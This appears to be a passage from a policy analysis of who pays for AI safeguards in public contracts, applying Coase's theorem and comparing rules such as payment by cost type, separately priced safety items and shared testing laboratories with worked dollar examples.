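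Coase's result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which he called "very unrealistic". He also set aside "questions of equity", which arise because the rule still determines who ends up richer. In public contracts, the result can fail in at least four ways.

**Costs of bargaining.** Coase's list of these costs includes finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that the other side keeps to it. The 200 contractors in the earlier example would save $8 million if the developer made its $1 million fix. But at least 25 of them would have to contribute to pay for it, even if each gave its full saving of $40,000. Each would do better by waiting for the others to pay, because every customer gets the repaired model. The fix may therefore never happen, even though it is worth eight times its cost. A duty on the developer, or a single negotiation by GSA, would avoid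 this problem.

Hidden information can prevent a purchase that would benefit both the company and the department. The company knows that the filter costs $100,000, but the department doesn't. If the company holds out for $190,000 and the department refuses to go above $150,000, they may fail to agree. The department may also be unable to tell a good filter from a bad one, and so pay for neither.

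Governments face a similar problem with developers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a tax on the harm that an AI system is expected to cause. In their model, the tax doesn't produce the best outcome because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they expect. They propose that the regulator either permit immediate release or order a limited trial and use its results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. An agency could similarly pay for a trial on a few hundred old claims before negotiating the price of safeguards.

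A company may lack the cash to finance a safeguard, even if the department would repay it later. A firm with few assets also has little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Weil proposes imposing extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. He argues that this works only if such accidents are common. The damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount if there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, but only ten times that amount if there were ten.

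A small company that reads the clause and decides not to bid never bargains over it. The department can't offer the company better terms because it doesn't know that the company exists, or that its bid would have been the lowest. Veterans don't make offers to the contracting officer either, even though they could gain more from a safeguard than it costs.

The objection is therefore strongest for a routine cost that every bidder knows in advance and can afford. It is weak for duties that GSA adds to signed contracts, for new kinds of safeguard and for small firms.

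### Rules for sharing a $600,000 requirement

The document company expects $240,000 of profit from its three-year, $3 million contract. Over the same period, it sells $9 million worth of the tool to hospitals. The department now adds a requirement that the company says will cost $600,000.

| Part of the requirement | Cost |
|---|---|
| Access controls that the company promised in an earlier contract but never installed | $100,000 |
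| Tests and filters that the hospitals will use too | $200,000 |
| Separate storage and records for government data | $120,000 |
| Outside audit and evidence | $120,000 |
| Retesting and integration caused by the other changes | $60,000 |

If the contractor pays for everything, its expected profit becomes a loss of $360,000. If taxpayers pay for everything, they buy $100,000 of controls that the contractor already had to provide and $200,000 of tests and filters that will mostly serve hospitals.

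**Payment by type of cost.** The department could pay only for new work that it specifically asked for. It would cover the separate storage, the audit and the retesting, which come to $300,000. It would also pay for a quarter of the shared tests and filters, or $50,000, because it accounts for a quarter of the tool's sales. Taxpayers would therefore pay $350,000. The company would pay the remaining $250,000 and could try to recover $150,000 from the hospitals.

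Dividing the cost by type of expense fits the fairness arguments better than any rule that makes one party pay for everything. But someone has to sort the expenses, and the company gains by classifying a general feature as one built for the government. For a contract of this size, the department could use fixed percentages for each category, which would be less exact but wouldn't require an audit of every timesheet.

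**Duties scaled to risk.** An agency can also reduce the total cost by asking for less where a failure would do little harm. Schoemaker (2024) proposed this for federal AI purchases in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, an issue brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The White House budget office had just set minimum practices for AI that affected people's safety or rights. Schoemaker objected that these rules treated a sorting arm on an assembly line the same as a missile's guidance system. He wanted more risk levels, with compulsory audits only at the higher ones.

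Policy moved away from tiered requirements. President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the rules in January 2025, and that April the budget office merged the two categories into one, called "high-impact AI". GSA's 2026 clause depends mainly on whether a language model handles government data, so a tool that sorts meeting notes can be subject to the same duties as one that reads disability claims. CMMC had levels, but the defence department suspended most of the outside audits that distinguished them.

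If the document tool searched only published regulations, meeting the requirement might cost $200,000 instead of $600,000. The saving would be worthwhile if the omitted safeguards would have prevented less than $400,000 of harm. Much of it would come from replacing the outside audit with a self-assessment, which can be unreliable. In a 2022 survey that Schoemaker cites, 70 percent of 300 defence suppliers said they complied with their cybersecurity duties, but only 13 percent met the minimum.

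LawAI's *Automated Compliance* (2026) suggests another way to lower the total cost, which is to delay a duty until AI tools can automate compliance. Delay would suit record-keeping better than urgent safeguards, because people remain exposed to the risk while the agency waits.

**A separately priced item.** Hong Kong has used this method for construction safety. Under the Development Bureau's *Pay for Safety Scheme* (2018), the government lists safety tasks in the contract and sets most of their prices. The contractor is paid for each task only after doing it properly. The aim is "to remove site safety from the realm of competitive tendering", since a firm can't win by offering less safety if every bid contains the same sum for it.

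Officials approved a trial of the scheme on three contracts in 1993, and by 2000 the scheme covered most large public works. The 2000 version also paid contractors for safety audits if they scored at least 70 percent for both their safety system and its use on site, and paid them for attending to the auditor whatever the score. An AI contract could likewise cover the cost of hosting an audit in every case and add a payment for passing.

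The safety items make up roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent of a Hong Kong contract. On a $3 million contract, 1.2 percent is $36,000, far too little for this requirement, so the department would need its own estimates. Suppose the department prices the $500,000 of new work at $450,000. Taxpayers then pay $450,000, and the company pays $150,000, made up of the remaining $50,000 and $100,000 for controls it already owed. If the company skips the audit, it loses that part of the payment. The method is harder to apply to AI than to building sites because an inspector can easily see whether a weekly safety walk took place, but not whether a filter works.

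**Shared facilities.** Suppose 20 suppliers use the same model and a public laboratory tests it for all of them at a cost of $1 million. If this saves each supplier $200,000 in tests and audit work, the total cost per supplier falls from $600,000 to $450,000, including $50,000 for the laboratory. Schoemaker recommended a government centre of excellence to support and oversee such assessments, with private auditors doing some of the work. He modelled this on FedRAMP, because its auditors examine a cloud product and a government office makes the final decision.

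Tech Policy Press' *Building an AI Superfund* proposed that the leading developers pay into a fund for AI's social harms. Congress could make them pay for a shared testing laboratory in the same way, instead of using taxpayers' money. Developers might then pass the cost on to contractors in the price of their models. The article acknowledges a strong argument that only the firms and people who misuse a model should be held responsible, but that argument is weaker for the cost of a test that all the model's customers need.

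The table compares what happens if the department adds the requirement to a signed contract with what happens if it announces the requirement and the payment rule before bidding. The last column assumes a competitive market with 60 percent pass-through. The company's share is before tax and includes anything it recovers from hospitals.

| Rule | Total cost | Taxpayers pay, signed contract | Company pays, signed contract | Taxpayers pay, announced before bidding |
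|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor pays | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $360,000 |
| Shareholders pay, and the price may not rise | $600,000 | $0 | $600,000 | $0, but the company would not bid |
| Public pays | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $360,000 |
| Payment by type of cost | $600,000 | $350,000 | $250,000 | $360,000 |
| Separately priced item | $600,000 | $450,000 | $150,000 | $360,000 |
| Duties scaled down for a low-risk tool, contractor pays | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
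| Shared laboratory, contractor pays the rest | $450,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 | $290,000 |

Four rules give the same $360,000 in the last column because bidders adjust the rest of their price. If the department promises to reimburse the full $600,000, for example, competition lowers the other part of the price by $240,000. This illustrates Coase's point and has the same limits. If full reimbursement makes the company careless and the bill rises by 15 percent, that adds $90,000 to the cost. A company that can't raise $600,000 in advance may bid under the reimbursement rule but not if it has to pay first.
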